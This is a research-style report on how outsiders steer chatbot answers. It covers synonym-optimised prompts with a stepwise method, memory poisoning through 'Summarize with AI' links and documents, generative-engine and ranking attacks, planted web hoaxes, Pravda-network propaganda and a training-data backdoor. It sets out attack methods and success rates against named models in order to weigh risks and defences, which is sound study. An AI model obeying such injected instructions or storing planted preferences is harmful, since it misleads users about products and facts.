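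There is good evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Simon and Altay note that in one such study the chatbot did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's secret MK-Ultra programme. They think models persuade people by giving facts and answering each person's arguments, which would make models more persuasive when the evidence supports their claims. Stafford, who is also optimistic in *Language models are persuasive*, expects some people to invent or distort facts for models to use, but does not expect facts to lose all their value.

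However, truth may give a persuader less of an advantage than this suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. In their own experiments, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The skill that lets a chatbot talk someone out of a false belief can also serve a dishonest sponsor. Whether this skill supports users' autonomy depends on who instructs the chatbot and whether its claims are true, which users often cannot judge.

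### What would change a sceptic's mind

A determined sceptic could dismiss almost any single experiment as artificial, so it helps to decide in advance which findings should count. Given the four claims, a sceptic should become more worried if researchers find that:

- outsiders can change the answers of widely used chatbots on average, across ordinary questions and repeated attempts, and not only with the most effective wording;
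- a chatbot that the public uses secretly favours products because a sponsor has paid or because its provider owns them (a model that promotes a sponsor on a researcher's instructions shows only that a company could do this);
- people using a chatbot for their own purposes spend their own money differently because of hidden influence, and the effect is larger than that of an ordinary advertisement or a high place in search results;
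- users do not notice the influence, or they learn about it and keep using the chatbot anyway;
- small effects build up over months of use.

Velez and colleagues found no clear evidence of a build-up in their weekly surveys, but they tested only one policy, for eight weeks.

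## Influence through suggested prompts and stored memory

Outsiders can easily influence a chatbot's answers when their words appear to come from the user, because the model then has no obvious reason to treat them as suspect. For example, a student may paste in a question about laptops that a stranger wrote, or click a link that makes the chatbot store a preference the student never had.

### Ready-made prompts

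Many people find it hard to write a good prompt, so others offer to do it for them. Prompt libraries are web pages of prompts to copy, prompt optimisers rewrite a user's draft, and some chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Rufus, suggest what to ask. Lin and colleagues studied what a dishonest supplier of prompts could achieve. They assume the supplier cannot alter the model or its system prompt, but can test prompts before giving them to users. The supplier succeeds if the model names a chosen brand more often and nobody becomes suspicious.

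The researchers first measured how much a question's wording affects the answer when nobody is trying to steer it. They had ChatGPT write several versions of questions such as which laptop is best, which gave them 524 prompts, 449 about 77 kinds of product and 75 about 11 social and political topics. They collected 1,000 answers to each prompt from each of six open models, which anyone can download and inspect. Google's Gemma never named Instant Pot near the start of its answers to one question about pressure cookers, and always named it in answers to another. But one question stressed durability and the other mentioned cooking presets, so a sensible adviser might also have answered them differently.

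Swapping a few synonyms keeps the meaning much closer. The researchers' method has four steps:

1. Take an ordinary prompt, called the base prompt, and list synonyms for some of its words. The dictionary for shopping questions had 94 words in 36 groups.
2. Generate every combination of these synonyms. One base prompt had 6,144 possible versions.
3. List the words that count as naming the target brand. For an Apple laptop, these might be "Apple" and "MacBook".
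4. Give each version a score, called the loss, and keep the version with the lowest.

The loss is calculated as follows:

loss = −log P(the next words belong to T, given the prompt)

Here T is the set of target words, and P is the probability the model assigns to them. If the model has a 5 percent chance of opening its answer with "Apple" or "MacBook", the loss is about 3.0. If other synonyms raise that chance to 10 percent, the loss falls to 2.3. The version with the lowest loss is therefore most likely to make the answer begin with the brand.

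A supplier can read this probability from an open model without generating any answers, so comparing thousands of prompt versions takes little computation. But a real answer may name the brand later on, so the probability is only a rough guide to how often the brand appears. The researchers therefore generated 1,000 answers to each selected prompt and counted how many mentioned the brand.

### The best case and the average

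For each model, Lin and colleagues produced 2,207 altered prompts designed to favour a particular brand or answer. The largest increase in the share of answers that mentioned the target was 78.3 percentage points. In another example, when they replaced "best" with "ultimate", "recommend" with "suggest" and "additional" with "extra" in a question about televisions, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned Samsung rose from 31.1 to 83.9 percent.

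Brands gained an average of 0.43 to 2.05 percentage points, depending on the model. This average excludes brands that the base prompt almost never produced and brands that it already produced more than half the time. With an average gain, a brand that originally appeared in 200 of 1,000 answers would appear in about 204 to 221. This gain is small, and it is the relevant figure for a sceptic who wants to see an effect across ordinary questions.

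Popular accounts tend to give only the larger figure. Plaisance's column, in the copy on QOSHE, reports that synonyms can make a chatbot more likely to mention a brand, "in some cases, up to 78 percent". This is close to the wording in the paper's abstract, and "up to" makes it defensible. But the researchers tried 2,207 altered prompts on six models, and this figure is the largest of more than 13,000 results. A search that wide will usually produce a dramatic result, and a reader who sees only the maximum cannot tell that most of the changes did very little.

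The average may still understate what a supplier could achieve, because a supplier can test many prompts and publish only those that work. However, a laptop maker benefits only from prompts that favour its own laptops, not from a large effect on another company's televisions, so its gain probably lies between the average and the maximum.

Even a small increase in brand mentions could be profitable. Lin and colleagues estimate that calculating the loss costs at most about 1.2 cents per prompt, while showing someone a social media advertisement costs 0.4 to 1 cent. By that comparison, three extra mentions of the brand would cover the cost. Persuading people to use the prompt is probably the hard part, and the estimate leaves out that expense.

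Plaisance also mentions a prompt library run by GoDaddy, a company that sells website services, just before giving the 78 percent figure, so a reader could easily conclude that GoDaddy's prompts are biased. The paper includes a screenshot of the library, showing prompts for planning advertising campaigns, only to illustrate what prompt libraries look like. Lin and colleagues give no evidence that the page manipulates anyone, and they don't identify any other supplier that uses their technique either.

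### What shoppers noticed and chose

Lin and colleagues recruited 845 US adults to test whether altered prompts affect people as well as models. Participants imagined shopping with a chatbot that suggests prompts. Each person read one prompt and one answer to it, then said which brand they would pick and which brands the chatbot had recommended. Half of the 12 groups saw a base prompt, and the other half saw an altered one. The table shows the percentage of participants who named the target brand. Asterisks mark statistically significant increases.

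| Product | Would pick it, base prompt | Would pick it, altered prompt | Noticed it, base prompt | Noticed it, altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 25.0 | 57.1* | 33.8 | 80.0* |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6 | 41.4* | 22.7 | 58.6* |
| Investment platform | 14.1 | 40.3* | 38.0 | 58.4* |
| Internet provider | 23.9 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 78.2* |
| Games console | 0.0 | 11.2* | 18.3 | 64.8* |
| Laptop | 5.3 | 7.1 | 61.3 | 74.3 |

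The altered prompts made people significantly more likely to pick the target brand in four of the six categories. Laptops were an exception, as most participants noticed the target brand whichever prompt they saw, but few wanted to buy it. Mentioning a brand evidently does not always make people want to buy it.

Participants also rated the prompts and answers for qualities such as clarity and bias, and said whether anything stood out. In 42 of 48 comparisons, their responses to the base and altered versions were statistically equivalent, so users would have had little reason to be suspicious. Participants rated the altered prompt about games consoles less clear than the original, but they liked the answers to the altered parcel delivery prompt more than the answers to the original.

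These effects are large, averaging about 20 points on the brand people would pick. But the researchers chose prompt pairs that had large effects on the models, for products that people cared about and might ask a chatbot about. The study therefore shows what a supplier's best prompts might do rather than the effect of a typical altered prompt. Participants also based their choice on only one answer and were not spending their own money.

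### Newer models

The models in these experiments were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and are now old. Lin and colleagues also tried their most successful prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that is also outdated, with mixed results. Changes that worked on one version of Llama 3 tended to work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a correlation of 0.86, but most other pairs of models had correlations below 0.4.

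Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the attack on current models. The nearest test is *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* by Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), who asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend products and services with web search switched on, and then reworded the questions. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of brands the answers shared divided by the number that appeared in either. If two answers list five brands each and have two in common, the overlap is 2 out of 8, or 0.25.

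When the researchers repeated the same question, the overlap was between 0.50 and 0.61. When they changed "best" to "top", or turned a question into a request, it fell to 0.29. Raising the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference. So the newer models are still sensitive to wording, even when they search the web. Part of the gap may exist because the repeated and reworded questions came from separate sets. Jack and colleagues work for a marketing firm, and they were not trying to favour any brand. Their results show that rewording changes the list, but not that a supplier could reliably push one company to the top.

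*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), an earlier study, found much more stability. The brands in ChatGPT's answers often overlapped by more than 0.6 when questions were reworded. Rewording mainly changed the format and the sources cited, and seldom displaced the leading brands, although Perplexity was more sensitive for some kinds of product. The studies may disagree because they used different models and questions. If leading brands are harder to displace, altered prompts would mostly help one lesser-known company at the expense of another.

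In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models short questions about 42 kinds of brand. When asked to "name" a laptop brand, the models most often answered Dell. When asked to "recommend" one, they most often answered Lenovo, and when Parikh followed up by asking which they would pick, the most common answer was Apple. Changing "name" to "recommend" changed the most common brand in 16 of the 42 categories, and adding the follow-up question changed it in 26.

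This weakness is slightly different, because naming a brand and recommending one are different tasks. A person might also name Nike first but recommend something else to a runner. But the models tended to switch to the same new brand, which might help a dishonest supplier, since a phrase that works on one model could work on many. Parikh used only bare questions, and a student who describes a budget and a bad back gives the model much more information than a single verb does.

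### "Summarize with AI" buttons

A copied prompt affects one conversation, but a planted memory lasts until someone deletes it. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant such memories with website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The technique works like this:

1. A reader clicks the button, expecting a summary of an article. The button is a link to a chatbot, and a ready-written prompt is part of the link's address.
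2. The chatbot opens with that prompt already in the message box and starts to answer it.
3. The prompt asks for the summary, but also asks the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the chatbot complies, it stores this alongside the reader's real preferences.
5. In a later conversation on a related subject, the chatbot may cite or recommend the company because it believes that the reader trusts it.

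A careful reader could notice the extra request that these buttons send to the chatbot. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots from Microsoft's demonstration on an invented website. The full address appears when the pointer rests on the button, the extra request is visible in the message box, and the stored entry shows up in the chatbot's settings. The technique relies on people not looking, which is likely when they have asked for a summary to save themselves some reading.

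This is a form of prompt injection. OpenAI's rule against obeying commands in web pages does not stop it, because the link puts the command into the user's message, which does have authority. Nothing in the wording shows that the student did not write the command.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products. In most of the examples Microsoft published, the company tells the chatbot to treat it as an authority worth citing, but in the most aggressive ones it tries to store whole passages of advertising in its memory. Free software produces the buttons, so a company can start by installing a website plug-in.

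These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many chatbots stored the request or whether anyone bought anything as a result. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The report's examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a multimillion-dollar contract on a rigged recommendation, are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security software and explains how customers can use it to search for these links, so the company benefits if they take the threat seriously.

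The numbers don't show how common the practice is either, because Microsoft does not say how many links it examined. A count based on email will also miss many of the buttons people see on websites.

Like the synonym study's finding, this one has been exaggerated in later accounts. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to "over 50 companies", apparently confusing the number of prompts with the number of companies. The entry also treats the harm as having already happened, on the grounds that Microsoft had tracked real attempts.

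### From a stored memory to a later answer

A planted memory only works if the chatbot stores it, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested these stages separately on six models in *Hidden in Memory*. They planted the memories through documents that a user asks the chatbot to read, not through links, so their results do not give a success rate for the buttons. In one example, a marketing page makes the chatbot remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink.

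The researchers compared a simple attempt, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, with one they refined by repeated testing. The table shows how often each model stored false memories about matters such as the user's preferences and beliefs. The last column shows how often a false memory, once retrieved, affected the model's behaviour in a later conversation on a related subject.

| Model | Stored, simple attempt | Stored, refined attempt | Affected later behaviour |
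|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 85% |

The simple attempt almost always failed on the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but they failed to resist the refined one. A company that installs a plug-in without refining its approach may therefore fail to influence ChatGPT, while a more skilled one could succeed. False memories that serve commercial manipulation were also among the easiest to plant.

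When all three stages are counted together, the refined attempts changed the model's behaviour in 41 to 74 percent of tests on related subjects, and in no more than 1 percent of tests on unrelated ones. This selectivity suits an advertiser. A false preference for one brand of laptop would rarely affect answers about essays or recipes, but could affect the answer when the student wants to buy a laptop. The student would have little chance of noticing anything odd beforehand.

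Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in their main experiment, so the results show that the problem exists in real products, but not how often an attack would succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since then.

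Real users accumulate many memories, which might bury a false one. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests this by having AI agents create large numbers of other memories before and after the false one is added. A single false memory could still influence behaviour in later sessions, but the effect varied substantially between memory systems. The provider's choice of memory system therefore matters as well as its choice of model.

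### Defences

The simplest protection against a rigged prompt is to write one's own. A student who types "Which laptop should I buy?" may get a less detailed answer than a polished prompt would produce, but no supplier has chosen the words. Someone who uses a copied prompt can ask the same question again in different words and check which brands still appear. If a brand is missing from the second answer, that does not prove the prompt was rigged, because chatbots' answers vary anyway.

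Lin and colleagues recommend that chatbots and prompt libraries warn people about prompts from untrusted sources. Their results suggest that a general warning would achieve little, because people could not tell the altered prompts from ordinary ones. The regular audits they also recommend are more promising. An auditor could run a supplier's prompt and several rewordings a thousand times each and check whether the supplier's version consistently favours one company. Providers could also make their models less sensitive to synonyms, which would help even users who never hear about the problem.

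Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking, to look through their chatbot's stored memories, and to delete any they do not recognise. A search-marketing expert quoted in The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026) recommends clearing the memory regularly. This removes planted memories, but the student also loses useful ones, such as the one about the bad back. Microsoft also suggests asking the chatbot to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may expose a planted memory, but only if the user is already suspicious, and the chatbot may give a plausible reason unrelated to the real one.

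Providers can do more than users. According to Microsoft, Copilot filters out known attack patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and control what it remembers. Pulipaka and colleagues tested similar measures. Telling the model not to form memories from outside documents hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 95 percent of the false memories. A more carefully developed instruction cut this to about 1 percent, but the rate rose to 15 percent when the researchers adapted their attack to it. On Kimi K2.6, the adapted attack raised the rate from 6 to 65 percent. With the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored no false memories, even under the adapted attack.

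Links should be easier to defend against than documents because the provider's software can detect that a message arrived through a link, even though the model cannot determine who wrote it. The software could show the user any memory proposed from such a message and store it only if the user agrees. The user would still get the summary.

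## Influence through web pages and training text

To plant a memory in someone's chatbot, a company has to get that person to click its link. But a web page can influence people who have never visited the company's website, because a chatbot may find the page while answering their questions. Developers may also include the page in the text they use to train later models.

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat claims from a new page within a day, and will usually stop once the page disappears or the search system stops returning it. Training is slower, because a developer must first collect the text and build a model from it. What the model learns then affects its answers even when it does not search, for as long as people use that model. This influence is also harder to remove, because the provider has to retrain the model or tune it to answer differently, whereas it can drop a page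 from its search results.

### Generative engine optimisation

Before a chatbot can cite a laptop maker's page, it has to search the web, find the page and use it in the answer. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(found, given a search) × P(cited, given found)

Suppose a chatbot searches the web for half of all laptop questions, finds a laptop maker's page in 10 percent of those searches, and cites the page 40 percent of the time it finds it. The page is then cited in 2 percent of answers to laptop questions. If the maker rewrites the page so that the chatbot cites it 60 percent of the time, the share rises to 3 percent. But if the new wording also means that the chatbot finds the page in only 6 percent of searches, the share falls to 1.8 percent, which is lower than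 before the rewrite.

Rewriting can backfire. In one experiment that Martinez describes, changing the main text of pages reduced citations by about 6 percent because the search stages selected the pages less often. A chatbot may also answer without searching, as ChatGPT did 57.8 percent of the time in a small study of Swiss queries.

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term "generative engine optimisation" and tested how rewriting a page that a chatbot has already found changes the page's share of the answer. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for each question and rewrote one of the five in nine ways. They measured each page's share by counting the words in the sentences that cited it, giving more weight to earlier sentences. The sentence in position p out of n had a weight of e^(−p/n), so in a ten-sentence answer the first sentence has a weight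 of 0.90 and the last 0.37.

An unaltered page had an average share of 19.3 percent of the answer. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 percent and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent, while repeating keywords, an old trick for fooling search engines, lowered it to 17.7 percent. The relative gain of 41 percent from quotations is the main source of the paper's well-known claim that optimisation can increase visibility "by up to 40%". Martinez complains that commercial accounts often turn this into a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The gain means only that a page the model had already been given took up more of the answer. The researchers also reported gains of up to 37 percent on Perplexity, but Martinez notes that they uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them.

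The shares in this experiment add up to 100 percent, so a page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115 percent and the top page lost 30 percent. They saw this as good news for small businesses that struggle to rank highly on Google. But Martinez describes a later benchmark in which only 3 of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area produced a significant improvement, and the gains shrank as more competitors adopted the same method. Relevance to the question and a place near the top of the retrieved text mattered more consistently than style. An honest laptop maker's best strategy is therefore probably to answer the questions that buyers ask, which also helps the buyers.

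### Attacks on product rankings

By 2024 researchers were also testing text written to influence the model rather than inform readers. In an experiment summarised by Martinez, Pfrommer and co-authors hid instructions in web documents and raised a target about three places in the rankings of one of Perplexity's models. Nestaas and co-authors used similar attacks to raise the rate at which chatbots recommended an invented camera from 34.0 to 59.4 percent. These attacks also began after the chatbot had received the pages, and providers have since replaced the products tested.

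The best evidence on current chatbots comes from Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*. They invented 80 brands in obscure product categories and published six versions of a product page for each on a real website, with the same specifications and almost the same price. One version had the original description and customer reviews, and a different optimisation method produced each of the other five. They then gave chatbots the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking. If wording made no difference, each version would come top about 17 percent of the time.

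The most successful method, CORE, repeatedly revises a text based on how a language model ranks it. The table shows how often three of the versions ranked first.

| System | CORE | Added statistics | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 76.3% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| Grok | 67.5% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 | 66.3% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.6% | 1.3% | 44.9% |

CORE had used some of ChatGPT's own rankings to improve its text, which may have given it an advantage there, but it did nearly as well on Grok and Gemini. Claude ranked the CORE version last on average. The researchers gave Claude the text directly instead of letting it open the pages, but other models that received the text the same way still preferred the CORE version. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal, and evidently not every capable model is susceptible to this kind of manipulation.

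These figures overstate what a real seller could achieve. The chatbots did not have to find the pages, had no independent reviews to consult and were comparing identical products. When ChatGPT received only the address of the brand's page and had to open the products from there, CORE's success rate fell to 46 percent. The order of the links also mattered. With equal prices, Gemini put CORE first for 82.5 percent of brands when the researchers shuffled the links, but for less than 30 percent under either of two fixed orders. The methods also rewrote the customer reviews, which a real seller could do only by faking testimonials. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of better advertising copy from the effect of fake reviews.

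Manipulation does more harm when the product is bad. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 kinds of attack in 600 cases where a seller controlled some of the sources. The attacks made shopping assistants recommend flawed products up to 83.2 percentage points more often. This figure is a maximum, like the 78 points for reworded prompts, and it too applies only when the assistant has already retrieved the seller's text.

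Some defences are easy to add. In the shopping experiments in *E-GEO* (2025), a short warning about questionable content in the model's instructions put blatant manipulation at a disadvantage, and the optimisation process shifted towards ordinary prose. Ordinary search filters help less. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which the search stage removed traditional spam, but text aimed at the model still worked. Martinez warns that stricter filters may penalise small businesses that describe their products honestly.

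### Where optimisation becomes deception

Rewriting a page for clarity and hiding a command in it both change the text that the model reads. Martinez proposes four tests to tell the two apart. The facts and their qualifications must remain true, and readers must be able to verify any statistics, reviews and references. The page must not contain hidden commands for the model. It must also disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly.

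The small laptop manufacturer that rewrote its website with accurate specifications passes these tests. It would fail if the new version had kept the original claim that the battery lasts fourteen hours but left out the words "with the screen dimmed".

Adding statistics often fails as well. Kong and colleagues checked the 80 product descriptions they had rewritten this way against the specifications, and all of them contained unsupported figures, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". An example in the founding paper similarly inserts "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about automation. Aggarwal and colleagues describe such edits as adding no "substantial new information", but a statistic that was not in the article is new information, and may be false.

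Product rankings published by sellers are a harder case. A laptop maker can publish an article called "The best laptops for students" and put its own at the top. According to a study that the BBC journalist Thomas Germain mentions in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, ChatGPT cites a company's list of this kind in about 44 percent of cases when someone asks for the best product. A student who reads the list on the maker's website knows whose opinion it is. If a chatbot repeats the ranking without naming the source, the student may take it for independent advice. On the account of Susser and colleagues, publishing such lists in the expectation that chatbots will obscure their origin is manipulative, even if every specification is correct.

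### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, Germain tested how little effort this takes by publishing a page on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". The page ranked him first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the claim. Landymore reports in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that Claude did not repeat it. Some answers at first suggested that the page might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", which seemed to help.

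The speed suggests retrieval, since no provider trains and releases a new model overnight. The trick also worked because no other page competed with it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself at the top, the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was because the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article said it was false.

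Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. The false claim soon disappeared. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google's AI Overview later said there were no prominent technology journalists known for competitive hot-dog eating, and that ChatGPT, when pressed, called the story misinformation. However, Germain had announced his deception on one of the world's largest news sites, which a company that quietly plants a claim about its own product will not do.

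Germain also found commercial examples. One brand of cannabis gummies got an AI system to falsely call its products "free from side effects". Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts drew on press releases from the businesses they recommended. These examples show that the tactic works outside stunts, but they don't show how often it works.

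Google's spam policies now explicitly cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" in its search results. They prohibit, for example, hidden text and mass-producing pages mainly to influence rankings. Google may lower a website's ranking or remove it from search results for breaking these rules. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google clarified the policy on 15 May 2026 without adding rules. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, adds that Google says it was already enforcing the existing rules. If so, Germain's page succeeded while they were in force. The policy applies only to Google Search, not to other companies' chatbots.

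### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers that have not been peer reviewed, about an invented eye condition called bixonimania. It supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids if they looked at screens too much.

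The papers were deliberately absurd. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated, "This entire paper is made up." Even so, chatbots were describing the disease as real by April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which summarises Chris Stokel-Walker's report in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini blamed it on too much blue light.

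*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted their article after *Nature* asked about it, according to the newsletter aicentral, and the server hosting the preprints has since removed them. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the *Cureus* article made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she gives no measurement. If she is right, a false claim can gain authority from people who repeat it without reading the source, as Germain's claim did from the BBC's coverage.

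Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment expecting the word to enter the models through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for training. But at least some of the early answers probably came from retrieval, because chatbots were repeating the claim within a few months of its publication, and developers usually stop collecting training text well before they release a model. Copilot also searches the web. Later models could have learned about the disease in training, though they could equally have learned that it was a hoax.

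Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help separate the two explanations. ChatGPT's more recent answers do not settle the matter. Futurism reports that ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* in 2026 described bixonimania as probably "made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific", but an answer a few days later described the disease as real. Different search results could have caused the change, but so could randomness in a chatbot's answers. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

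How people asked also mattered. A question that names bixonimania leads the chatbot to the fake papers, because nobody else had written about it. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned a lot of screen time. An ordinary patient was therefore much less likely to hear about the disease than some accounts imply. One widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with it, but aicentral points out that this number is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

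### The Pravda network and data voids

Researchers disagree about whether a government has done something similar on a much larger scale. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder found that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

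A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). NewsGuard concluded that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate.

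| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, all of them also in NewsGuard's audit |
| Questions | Based on 15 false stories from the network | 13, of which 5 came from NewsGuard, 5 concerned other obscure claims and 3 concerned widely debunked claims |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.5% | 5% (21 of 416) |

Alyukov and colleagues included some easier questions, but this explains only part of the difference. They collected 32 answers to each question, or 160 answers to the five from NewsGuard. Even if all 21 false answers had been among those 160, the rate would have been only 13 percent. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the six additional chatbots, the remaining NewsGuard stories, or how NewsGuard worded its questions and classified the answers.

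Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also say that it failed to distinguish answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. This last criticism is hard to reconcile with the breakdown in The Decoder, which lists 48.2 percent of the answers separately as debunking the claim and 18.2 percent as inconclusive. But without the full set of questions, outsiders cannot check NewsGuard's higher figure.

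The study's other main finding concerns data voids, questions that few reliable pages address, so poor sources dominate the search results. Chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 of the 416 answers. Fourteen of these answered NewsGuard's questions, and the other 20 answered the researchers' own questions about obscure claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. If the network had influenced the models broadly, it should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, which suggests that a provider's choice of search system matters at least as much as the network's output.

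Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves. The data void explanation also has a limit. Of the 21 answers that repeated a false claim, 17 did not use a Pravda link to support it, so those claims may have come from other websites, from training or from the model's own errors.

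The study's subtitle says that chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation "reflect information gaps, not manipulation", but both can contribute. Lawfare argues that propagandists exploit data voids by repeating a story across fringe websites until AI systems pick it up. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of targeting neglected subjects. This is evidence against a precise strategy, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some data voids by chance. It therefore helps to supply the bad sources that chatbots rely on when a void leaves them little else.

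The threat is therefore narrower than readers might assume from NewsGuard's headline figure. A chatbot will probably draw on reputable sources when asked about a major event in the war in Ukraine, but may not when asked about an obscure rumour. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more reliable reporting on neglected subjects, and warnings when a search finds few good sources. Both would help whether or not anyone had deliberately exploited the lack of good sources.

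Their own study was small, in English, and run on a single day in April 2025, using models that companies have since replaced. In an informal test that November, a writer at the Australian university UTS (2025) put some of NewsGuard's questions to chatbots again. ChatGPT and Copilot both dismissed two of the false stories and linked to fact-checkers. Broader audits from 2026 still find many weak sources. In one that Martinez cites, the share of credible sources ranged from 71 to 86 percent across chatbots and subjects.

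### Text planted for training

These audits mostly show what chatbots find when they search. It is much harder to tell whether propaganda has affected a model's training. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, describes one possible route. Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites, and developers train their models on Wikipedia. DFRLab also found the network's content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, but the chatbots could have found it through web searches.

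Getting a model to recognise a product is also easier than getting the model to recommend it. Martinez describes a study of 112 start-ups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4 percent of their products when the researchers named them, but mentioned them only 3.3 percent of the time when asked more general questions to which the products would have been relevant answers. A little-known laptop maker could therefore publish enough for a model to describe its laptop accurately, and the model could still almost never mention that laptop when a student asks which one to buy.

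A deliberate attack may need little text, at least for some purposes. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a data poisoning experiment on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text in which an unusual phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt. The largest model had learned from about twenty times as much text as the smallest, yet it needed roughly the same number of planted documents, so larger training sets may not dilute an attack.

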